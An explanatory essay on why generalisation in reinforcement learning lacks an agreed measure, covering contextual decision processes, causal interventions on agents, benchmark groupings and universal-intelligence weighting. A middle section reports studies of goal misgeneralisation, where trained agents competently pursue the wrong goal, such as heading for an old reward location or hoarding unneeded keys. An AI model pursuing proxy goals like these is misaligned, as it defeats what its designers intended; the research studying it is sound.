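# Why Quantifying Generalisation in Sequential Decision-Making Remains an Open Problem

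## What generalisation means for an agent that acts in steps

Sequential decision-making is the study of choices made in sequence, where each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. Examples include a robot crossing a warehouse, a program playing a video game and a controller flying a racing drone. Researchers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, which means running the system through many attempts, scoring each one, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Generalisation is how well the trained system then performs in a warehouse, in a game level or on a race track that its training did not include. Researchers can test a drone controller on any particular track by flying it there, but they have no agreed number for how well it will do across all the tracks that nobody has flown.

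### An agent in a room

A small example is enough to define the terms. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, a square, tiled room contains one reward pill. A simulated robot starts somewhere in the room and moves one tile north, south, east or west at each step. The run ends when the robot reaches the pill.

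The robot is the agent, a system that repeatedly observes, acts and receives the consequences. The room is the environment, a specific world with fixed rules, layout and reward. The reward is a number the environment gives at each step, such as 1 for reaching the pill and 0 otherwise. One run is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Training changes the policy, while testing records its returns without changing it.

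Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a pill collected at step 2 adds 0.81 to the return, and a pill collected at step 12 adds about 0.28. So even a flawless agent's return depends on where the pill lies, which matters when comparing scores.

The standard formal model of one environment is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, r, T, p). S is the set of states, here every position the robot can occupy. A is the set of actions, r is the reward function, and p(s₀) gives the probability of each starting state. T(s′ | s, a) is the transition function: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about T, which Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, writes as

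P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The room satisfies this because the robot's next tile depends only on its current tile and the direction it moves. Solving the process means finding the policy π with the highest expected return, written R(π, M) for an environment M.

The agent often cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations O and a function φ that maps each state to an observation, and the agent receives only φ(s). If the robot sees only the tiles next to it, most spots in the middle of the room look identical, and a policy that uses only the current view cannot take into account which parts the robot has already searched. The policy needs memory, so it takes the history of observations and actions as its input.

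### From one room to a class of rooms

In a single room the robot can do very well by memorising a route. A claim of generalisation is about a whole collection of environments, and the usual way to write such a collection down is the contextual Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the fullest definition, building on a version from Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. The state splits into two parts, (s′, c). The sub-state s′ changes as the agent acts. The context c stays constant for the whole episode. In the room, s′ is the robot's position and c is the tile that holds the pill. The full tuple is

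(S′, A, O, r, T, C, φ, p(s′ | c), p(c)),

where C is the set of contexts, p(c) is the probability of each context, and p(s′ | c) gives the starting positions for a given context. The rewards, the transitions and the observations may all depend on c. The set of actions may not. The definition also requires T to give probability zero to any step that would alter c.

A context c works like a level number, in that fixing it gives one ordinary environment, M_c. In Procgen, OpenAI's suite of generated arcade-style games, the context is the random seed that produces a level. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions and orientations of the gates as the context for drone racing. Kirk and colleagues also suggest medical treatment as an example, where each patient is a context because patients react differently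 to the same tests and drugs.

The context an agent acts in is distinct from random noise. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) separates the parameters that define an environment, such as the mass of an object that a robot has to handle, from noise that changes at every step, such as shifting wind. Success with one object in gusty conditions is no evidence that the robot can handle heavier ones. One could formally treat the random seed behind the noise as another context, but Kirk and colleagues don't, because nobody can choose the noise in the real world.

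The definition doesn't specify whether the agent can observe c. The robot might receive the pill's coordinates or have to search for it. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for making the context explicit in training, but acknowledges that the field lacks a principled understanding of how learning rules and network designs should use it.

With this in place the test itself is simple to state. Choose a set of training contexts C_train and a set of test contexts C_test, both from C. Restricting the class to a subset means giving every context outside it a probability of zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to one again. If the room has 100 tiles and the pill is equally likely to lie on any of them, each context has weight 1/100; restrict the class to the 25 southernmost tiles and each has weight 1/25. The expected return over a class is the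 average over its contexts,

R(π, M) = E[R(π, M_c)], with c drawn from p(c).

Kirk and colleagues call the resulting task zero-shot policy transfer. A learning algorithm interacts with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps and episodes and produces a policy, and the objective is that policy's expected return over the test contexts:

J(π) = R(π, M restricted to C_test).

The standard Procgen protocol has this form, with training on 200 seeds for 25 million steps and testing on the full range of seeds. Current work still follows it. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite set of training environments to learn policies that generalise to unseen ones. It notes that a policy typically overfits when there are few training environments, even if they come from the same distribution as the test environments.

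### What "zero-shot" rules out

Older work in reinforcement learning used "generalisation" more narrowly, to mean sensible behaviour in new states of one environment. For example, a robot trained in a single room might have to act in a corner it never visited during training, but the room, its contents and the rules would be the same. Zero-shot generalisation, as Kirk and colleagues use the term, requires environments that differ from those in training.

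It also rules out learning from the test environments. Meta-learning trains a system to pick up new tasks quickly, but many of its methods don't qualify because they let the agent practise in the new environment before it is scored. Domain adaptation doesn't qualify either, because it uses data from the target environment. The agent may still use memory within an episode. For example, the robot may notice that the south of the room is empty and search the north, but it can't use what it learned in a second episode.

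This rule is strict, and Kirk and colleagues concede that real deployments will often be able to relax it. They defend it on the practical grounds that an agent that keeps learning after deployment must still perform acceptably from the first day, and that when a policy needs an expensive audit, each update requires another one.

Studies of language-model agents use a broader notion of generalisation. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) separates unseen tasks in a familiar environment from unseen environments, where states, actions and dynamics may all differ. A change in the available actions alone falls outside the contextual model above, which holds the action set A fixed.

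### Why held-out examples do not settle the matter

Supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples, has an accepted way to measure generalisation. Researchers set some examples aside, train the program on the rest, and measure its average error on the held-out examples. If these come independently from the same source as the inputs the program will receive later, that average estimates its later error.

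Researchers can test how well an agent generalises by holding out environments, as supervised learning holds out examples. Deep reinforcement learning was late to adopt this practice. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues wrote that splits between training and test conditions were not common practice in the field, and that researchers compared algorithms by their training return. By 2023, Kirk and colleagues could list 55 environments suitable for testing zero-shot generalisation. Such splits have become more common, but the scores they produce are less informative than test scores in supervised learning.

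Generalisation is hard to measure partly because an agent's own actions determine which states it encounters, whereas an image classifier's test photographs stay the same whatever it predicts. One odd action early in an episode can take the agent somewhere its training never covered. Kirk and colleagues add that a test score is a good guide when the test resembles the eventual use, but that benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning are often very unlike the real tasks people have in mind.

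Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated a less obvious difficulty with a task made as close to supervised learning as possible. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name the category. A right answer ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong answer gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right label, and a standard algorithm learns to do that. On a new picture, it sometimes guesses wrong and then repeats the same wrong label at every following step, because the picture has not changed and its policy maps each picture to one label. A variant that works by elimination, trying its second choice and then its third, receives at most nine penalties, because the dataset has ten categories. The two agents perform equally well in training but get quite different returns on new pictures.

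Their other illustration is a thought experiment about a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read the training zoos' maps perfectly, so map-reading is the best policy there. In new zoos it reads the maps imperfectly, and if it succeeds less than 95% of the time, peeking would have been better. The policy with the best training return can therefore be the wrong one to deploy, even when the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos.

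Ghosh and colleagues offer a formal remedy. They define a partially observable process in which each episode draws one environment from all those consistent with the training evidence, without telling the agent which. They prove that a policy's return in this process equals its expected return at test time, assuming that the true environment comes from the analyst's prior distribution. One might defend such a prior for pictures of clothing, but it is hard to see where one would come from for every warehouse a robot may enter, so in practice the difficulty becomes choosing the prior.

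### What a full measure would have to supply

Déletang and colleagues write that quantifying generalisation in sequential decision-making "is still an open problem". They adopted a working definition, under which an agent generalises robustly when it completes any task within a desired class of environments. Nobody can test every environment in such a class, and an average over the tested ones may hide those where the agent fails, so they divided the class into groups and estimated the success rate in each.

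The problem was still open in 2026, when Green and colleagues wrote that there is "no consensus on how to measure generalization" in reinforcement learning. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) knew of no earlier principled method for comparing agents, only brute-force counts of successes. Kirk and colleagues doubt that a single general measure of progress exists, because objectives may conflict across so broad a family of problems. That is a good argument against a single measure for every class of environments, but it doesn't rule out a sound measure for one class stated in advance.

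The formula for J(π) gives a fair idea of what such a measure would need, partly through what is missing from it.

1. A class of environments, the set C. The formalism accepts any set at all, including hopeless ones. If the pill pays 1 in some rooms and costs 1 in others, and nothing visible distinguishes them, no amount of training in some rooms prepares an agent for the rest.

2. Weights, the distribution p(c). Take a robot that fetches the pill from each of the 25 southern tiles and from none of the other 75. If all tiles are equally likely its success rate is 25%. If the pill lies in the south nine times out of ten, the rate is 90%. The robot is the same in both cases.

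3. Comparable scores, and a rule for combining them. A discounted return of 0.28 is perfect when the pill is twelve steps away and poor when it is two steps away. Dividing by the best attainable return would fix this in the room, but for drone racing Green and colleagues found it infeasible to compute optimal solutions for a large number of tracks. And J takes the mean, which is only one way to combine scores; somebody worried about crashes may care more about the worst track.

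4. A distance from training. C_train does not appear in J at all. A robot that trained in the south and scores 90% with pills one row further north gets the same J as one that scores 90% with pills against the far wall, though most people would say the second has generalised more.

5. An estimate with known error from few tests. J is an average over every test context, and in practice researchers sample. Green and colleagues flew each policy 25 times on each of 40 unseen tracks, which makes 1,000 simulated runs. Gate positions vary continuously, so those 40 layouts stand in for infinitely many, and extra runs on a track already in the sample reduce the uncertainty about that track alone.

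## Dividing the environments into groups and testing each

Without a full measure of generalisation, researchers can evaluate agents without relying on a single number. Déletang and colleagues count an agent as generalising robustly when it completes any task in a desired class. They relate this requirement to uniform performance and to robustness against adversarial attacks. By this standard, the robot fails if it never finds the pill in one room out of a thousand.

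The definition is too strict to apply literally, because an agent whose actions are partly random will sometimes fail even in environments it handles well. Déletang and colleagues instead estimate the agent's success rate in each group of environments. They don't state how high that rate has to be, so anyone who uses the method has to pick a threshold.

### The pick-up room

Their example is again the square room with one reward pill, where they trained two agents from random starting positions. The pill could be anywhere in agent A's training rooms, but only in the southern quarter of agent B's. Suppose an analyst doesn't know this and tests both agents only in rooms that happen to have the pill in the south. Agent A collects it with probability 0.988 and agent B with probability 0.965, so the analyst would probably conclude that both generalise.

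A better experiment uses an intervention, a deliberate change to one feature of an environment to see how behaviour responds. Déletang and colleagues drew a starting state from the test rooms, moved the pill to an arbitrary location, let the agent act, and recorded whether it collected the pill. They did this 1,000 times for each agent and grouped the runs by the quarter of the room that held the pill.

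| Where the pill lies | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| South, in the original test rooms | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| South, after the intervention | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

In their notation, the bottom row is P(R = 1 | do(G = n)), where R = 1 means that the agent collected the pill and G is the quarter of the room that holds the pill. The "do" means that the analyst set G to north rather than waiting for it to take that value. Waiting would not have worked, because the pill is never in the north of the original test rooms.

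Agent B now has three scores. Over rooms like the original test rooms, it scores 0.965. Over the whole room, with each quarter weighted equally, it scores (0.986 + 0.711 + 0.507 + 0.230)/4, or about 0.61. If generalisation has to hold everywhere, its score is its result in the worst quarter, 0.23. All three are defensible summaries of the same policy, and dividing the class doesn't determine whether to report an average or a worst case. The choice hardly matters for agent A, whose three scores are 0.988, 0.987 and 0.985.

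Agent B's success falls as the pill moves away from the south, which Déletang and colleagues take as a sign of some generalisation to nearby locations. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because B does much better in the west than in the east, and in a square room both are equally far from the south. The four success rates aren't enough to explain the difference between east and west.

The scores aren't very precise either. If the runs were spread evenly over the quarters, each score is based on about 250 runs. The estimates also start from a flat prior, which is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the count, so even 250 successes in 250 runs give 251/252, or 0.996. Agent A's 0.988 would then correspond to about two misses. The gap between agent B's two southern scores may just be sampling error, and Déletang and colleagues give no intervals for the scores.

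### Success for the wrong reason

The pick-up experiment varies the position of the pill, which obviously matters. An agent can also succeed by following a feature that nobody thought about, and Déletang and colleagues built a second environment to show how. It is a T-shaped maze with a floor of either grass or sand and a pill at the end of either the left or the right corridor. They trained one agent, the two-maze agent, only in mazes where the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. They trained another, the four-maze agent, on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

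In mazes with the usual pairing of floor and pill, both agents go left with probability 0.996 when the pill is on the left. The analysts then switched the pill's position at random and left the floor unchanged. The four-maze agent still reached a pill on the left with probability 0.996. The two-maze agent had learned to use the floor to choose a corridor, so its probability of reaching the pill dropped to 0.536 on the left and 0.473 on the right. When the analysts changed the floor instead, the two-maze agent's choice of corridor followed the floor at least 98.7% of the time, while the four-maze agent's choice was close to even.

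The arithmetic behind 0.536 explains how observation misled. Write E for the end the agent chooses, L for the location of the pill and F for the floor. Watching the agent in ordinary mazes estimates

P(E = left | L = left) = Σ_f P(E = left | F = f, L = left) · P(F = f | L = left),

while moving the pill independently of the floor estimates

P(E = left | do(L = left)) = Σ_f P(E = left | F = f, L = left) · P(F = f).

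The two formulas differ only in the weight of each floor. In ordinary mazes a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so that floor has weight 1 and the other has weight 0. After the intervention each floor has weight 1/2. The two-maze agent almost always goes left on one floor and almost never on the other, so its probability of going left after the intervention is about 1/2.

This example also shows that grouping environments by one feature at a time can hide a pattern in an agent's failures. The two-maze agent nearly always succeeds in mazes with the familiar pairing of pill position and floor, and nearly always fails in mazes with the reversed pairing. If the mazes are grouped by pill position alone, or by floor alone, the agent succeeds about half the time in each group and seems to be guessing. The pattern appears only when the mazes are grouped by both features at once.

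Sometimes an agent relies on its own position. In another maze used by Déletang and colleagues, a floor tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the end, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. An agent with no internal memory chose the correct end with probability 0.990 for one cue and 0.977 for the other. The researchers suspected that it walked along a different wall for each cue, using the nearest wall as its memory. When they pushed the agent to the opposite wall partway down the corridor, its success probability fell to 0.107 and 0.004. An agent with internal memory recovered from the same push and scored 0.996. More runs without the push would not have revealed which agent was using the wall.

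Video games have the same problem. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and trained agents use the paddle's position to work out where the ball is. The usual way to inspect such an agent is to map which pixels influence its actions, but this doesn't reveal the problem because the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore change the games themselves by overwriting values in the game's memory. For instance, they hold the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. Their suite, HackAtari, contains more than 224 such variations.

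An agent's score may drop after a change because the agent relied on the wrong feature or because the change made the game harder. Blüml and colleagues try to rule out the second explanation by testing on simplifications. They had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play a changed version. Human scores rose on 13 of the games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA agents, which held up better than any others that used only pixels, lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15. This is good evidence that these agents rely on shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because the researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents struggled with them.

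Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that the difficulty remains even under generous assumptions. They assume that an agent chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the training environment. In their example, a system chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of ordinary patients and treatment 0 in 40%. The analyst wants to know what the system would choose for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Two internal models can agree on everything observable in ordinary patients and still differ about these patients. In one model, treatment 0 succeeds in 20% of them and treatment 1 in 80%, so the system would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds in 80% and treatment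 1 in 40%, so it would choose treatment 0. The analyst therefore cannot determine the system's choice even from a perfect record of its behaviour with ordinary patients.

Bellot and colleagues derive bounds that let an analyst use past behaviour to rule out some actions in the new environment. This is easier when the condition imposed there was common in training and hardest when it was rare, which is when an analyst most needs a test.

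### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The two-maze agent walked straight to the end of a corridor, but not the one with the pill. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this as a distinct kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach, whereas in a capability failure it does nothing sensible.

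Researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. An agent in the game CoinRun did the same with a coin that had always been at the right-hand end. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, which they enlarged step by step. The mouse succeeded more often in fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

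In another version, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because the training reward didn't distinguish "go to yellow things" from "go to lines". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity: two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. The paper proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation.

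A table of success rates doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. Sorting the cheese mazes by the position of the cheese would show that the agent does well in the upper right and badly elsewhere, much like agent B in the pick-up room. But B's 0.230 in the north doesn't show whether it was unable to find its way there or was heading for the place where pills used to be.

To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compute two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes: p_agt(τ), averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ), averaged over policies with no particular aim. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal came out at 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the old location of its goal, and 0.07 for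 one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

An agent can also have a high success rate while doing something nobody asked for. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a key, open a door and collect a reward, always with the door closed at the start. When the door was open, the agent still fetched the key with probability 0.996, and it collected the reward almost every time. This agent meets the definition of robust generalisation. The same habit did more harm in a maze by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent earned rewards only for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the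 last chest, although it needed only half. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports something similar for an agent built on a language model. The agent succeeded every time when a key opened a door in its way, but after the researchers removed the door, a useless key still influenced its behaviour.

Changing the training objective may help prevent goal misgeneralisation. Regret is the best attainable return in an environment minus the return the agent got. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard one, but they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest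 expected regret. An analyst would therefore still have to test the finished agent.

### Predicting behaviour from the training history

All these tests involve running an agent in a group of environments and observing what it does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict this behaviour from how the agent was trained.

Brown and Young's agents are small neural networks that move through 8 × 8 mazes towards a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Training has one or two stages of 3 million steps, each with a fixed goal object. Twelve agents had one stage and 96 had two. Another 190 training pipelines, many with distractor objects that carry no reward, brought the total to 298 agents. Every test maze contains two objects, and Brown and Young record which one the agent reaches, if either. The tests are again divided into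 groups, one for each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair.

Most of the agents ranked objects consistently, although nothing in training rewarded them for it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and checked whether the agent more often reached the higher-scoring object of a pair. It did in 89.73% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores, not counting near ties. Shape influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Goals from the first stage still influenced the agents somewhat after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, that feature's influence grew and the agent learned the new feature only weakly.

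To predict these preferences, the researchers use a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape, and simulates training on those. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros that marks an object's colour and shape. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to another. If the maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a is exp(v_a)/(1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

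Simulating a training stage means changing w in small steps to increase

J = Π + τh(Π).

Π is the probability of reaching the goal object when it is alone in the maze. The entropy h(Π) is largest when Π is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain, and τ (here a constant, not a path) sets the strength of this effect. The slope of J is proportional to 1 − τv, so w stops changing when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a v of about 1.43 and a predicted success rate of about 81%. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced, so an early goal can persist.

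Training on one object also changes the value of others. If w starts at zero, an object φ′ ends up with a fraction φ′·SSᵀφ / φ·SSᵀφ of the goal's value. With the fitted numbers, an agent trained to reach a red cross should give a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond only 29%, which reflects the preference for shape over colour.

The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young score it by KL divergence, a measure of mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities that is zero for a perfect prediction. On training pipelines they had kept out of the fit, the mismatch was 0.153, against 0.368 for a predictor that gives all three outcomes equal probability. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also beat this baseline on agents with two, with a mismatch of 0.185 against 0.378. The model predicted the preferred object correctly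 in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% after setting aside the episodes that ended at neither object. Both percentages are probably slightly too high, because they come from the agents used to fit the model.

It's less clear that the model captures how goals develop over time. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well on unseen pipelines, at 0.155, although a version that considered only the last stage did much worse, at 0.207. The experiments cover only one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages, with one training run per pipeline. The researchers also had to list the relevant features, colour and shape, before they could predict anything, and making that list for a warehouse robot would be a large part of the problem.

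### Choosing the groups

Current tests of robots divide environments in much the same way. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes LIBERO, a standard benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on instruction, and varies the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 69.6% of the tasks overall, but in 93.3% of those with new backgrounds and 31.9% of those with new starting positions. The separate results are much more useful to a developer than the total because they help identify what needs fixing.

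Scores can still vary widely within a group. OpenVLA-OFT averages 56.4% with changed cameras, but it scores 88.3% on one set of tasks in that group and 38.7% on another. Comparisons between groups are also uncertain. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% over 10,030 variants, and cautions that the categories differ in difficulty and composition. If a robot scores higher with new lighting than with new camera angles, it may be worse at handling viewpoints, or the benchmark may have moved the camera a long way and changed the light only a little.

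Researchers have to decide how large each change is, as well as which features to change. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the robot benchmark splits its seven kinds of change into 21 components and sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty by how many of four existing models completed them. The levels describe what was hard for those four models, and a different four might have produced a different order. Déletang and colleagues say that finding the right hypotheses is the main challenge of their method, that it can take a lot of labour, and that they don't know how to automate it. The floor in the grass-sand maze was easy to spot, but they don't expect it to be that easy in general.

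Even with a good list of features, the number of groups grows quickly. Ten features with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and 250 runs in each would take more than 262 million runs. Testing the features one at a time needs only 40 groups, but it can miss cases like the two-maze agent.

An intermediate option that needs fewer runs is to choose all ten features at random in every run and then group the runs by the values of each pair of features. This makes 720 groups, and each run belongs to 45 of them, so 4,000 runs give each group about 250. This method would have exposed the two-maze agent, but it would probably not expose a failure that requires five particular values at once. In a group that fixes two of those values, the other three occur together in only one run out of 64, so the success rate would drop by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for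 chance.

Interventions also require control over the environment. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues use makes each run a fixed function of a random seed, so an analyst can rewind a run, change one thing and let it continue. An analyst can't do this in a real warehouse. Where there is no simulator, Déletang and colleagues suggest using other agents to infer what an agent would have done. In one example, they saw an unknown agent take a red pill in a room with one gate open, and asked what it would have done had the other gate been open. They trained one reference agent to seek red pills and another to seek green ones, and used them to estimate a 0.992 probability that the unknown agent would again have taken a red pill. But nobody can check such an estimate by experiment, and it's reasonable only if the unknown agent resembles the reference agents.

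An analyst doesn't need every combination at the start, which is the best reply to the objection that there are too many to test. Déletang and colleagues accept that a first division may be crude and propose refining it, for example by dividing the pill's location more finely for agent B. The north, east and west need a closer look before the south does. The work then grows with the number of places where the agent does badly, and most of the million combinations may never need their own group.

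Refining only the weak groups works as long as the failures are visible in the crude groups. Suppose the southern quarter has 25 tiles and an agent misses the pill a third of the time on one of them and never on the others. Its success rate in the south would be about 0.987, almost exactly agent B's score there, so the analyst would have no reason to divide the south further.

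## Choosing the environments and their weights

Agent B's average of 0.61 in the pick-up room depended on giving each quarter equal weight. Two environments are enough to show how much a generalisation score depends on the class of environments and their weights.

### Two environments and no cue

In one environment the reward is on the left, and in the other it is on the right. Both look the same to the agent, which picks a side once and receives 1 if it picks correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the left-hand environment has weight w and the agent goes left with probability q, its expected score is

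wq + (1 − w)(1 − q).

With w = 0.5, the score is 0.5 for every value of q. Always going left, always going right and tossing a coin are equally good, and training cannot improve the score. With w = 0.9, the score is 0.1 + 0.8q, so always going left scores 0.9 and always going right scores 0.1.

A cue or a second try breaks the tie. If a lamp marks the side with the reward in both environments, an agent that goes to the lamp scores 1 under any weights. If the agent gets a second try, switching sides after a miss always finds the reward, while repeating the first choice finds it half the time under equal weights. Going to the lamp and switching after a miss work because the two environments share some structure. In the first case the lamp is always next to the reward, and in the second the reward stays in place between tries.

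A larger class of environments can remove that advantage. If we add two environments where the lamp marks the wrong side and weight all four equally, the agent that follows the lamp scores 0.5 again. In the second-try version, we can add two environments where the reward changes sides after the first try. Switching after a miss then succeeds in three of the four environments, but so does repeating the first choice.

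### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that a tie of this kind holds for search problems in general. A search problem is a function f that assigns one of finitely many costs to each point in a finite set. A search algorithm tries points one at a time, choosing each new point on the basis of the costs it has seen so far. Let d be the sequence of costs it has seen after trying m different points. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, the theorem says that

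Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sums run over every possible function f. Any performance measure that depends only on d therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

For example, there are eight functions that assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of three points. Whichever point an algorithm tries first, four of the functions give 0 and four give 1. Whichever point it tries next, half of the functions that match the first value give 0 and half give 1. Each of the four possible sequences of two values therefore comes from exactly two functions, however the algorithm chooses its points. If all eight functions have equal weight, the two values it has seen carry no information about the third.

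The theorem requires an average over all functions with equal weight, and it doesn't count computing time or repeat visits to the same point. Most of these functions have no pattern to exploit. Wolpert and Macready explain that under other weights, average performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the distribution of problems, which is why many search methods work well in practice.

The theorem doesn't directly cover agents that act in steps. In a search problem, trying one point doesn't change the value of any other, but an agent's move changes what it can do next. Wolpert and Macready also prove a version in which the values change over time, but those changes don't depend on which points the algorithm tries. So Kirk and colleagues claim only that "some analogy" of the theorem applies to generalisation, and that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.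 They therefore think a single general measure of progress is unlikely.

The analogy is a convincing objection to a measure that weights every environment equally, but hardly anyone wants a measure that gives a warehouse the same weight as a world where the shelves move at random. It is a weaker objection to a measure with unequal weights, if those weights can be justified.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

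Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weights for every environment that a computer could simulate. They wanted a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined it as

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The best attainable total still differs between environments, even though they share the same cap.

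K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 32 times as much as one with a 25-bit description. Equal weights aren't possible because E is infinite.

Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. A person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on average under these weights, even if it sometimes fails.

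Complexity here is different from difficulty, since an environment with elaborate rules is very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weighting also gives specialised agents low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low Υ because chess is only one environment in the sum and not an especially simple one.

As a measure of generalisation, Υ has the advantage of fixing the class of environments and their weights together. Like J(π), it is a weighted total, but it has no separate training set. An agent can learn within each environment throughout the interaction, so Υ rewards fast learning as well as what the agent knew at the start.

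Nobody can compute Υ, because it depends on K(μ). To establish K(μ), a researcher would have to show that no program shorter than the shortest one found describes μ. Some of those shorter programs never finish running, and no general procedure can identify every program that never finishes. A researcher who finds a 40-bit description of μ therefore knows only that K(μ) is at most 40.

### The choice of reference machine

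The length of the shortest program also depends on the language it is written in. Formally, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the one used to define K is called the reference machine. One universal machine can simulate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines raises any complexity by at most that length. A few dozen extra bits hardly matter for a string of a million bits, but they matter in Υ because its weights are powers of two. A shift of just 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

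Suppose agent X succeeds only in environment 1, which has a complexity of 20 bits, and agent Y succeeds only in environment 2, which has a complexity of 25 bits. Agent X then scores 32 times as much as agent Y. If environment 1 has a complexity of 30 bits on another reference machine and environment 2 still has a complexity of 25, agent Y scores 32 times as much as agent X.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change in this way. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

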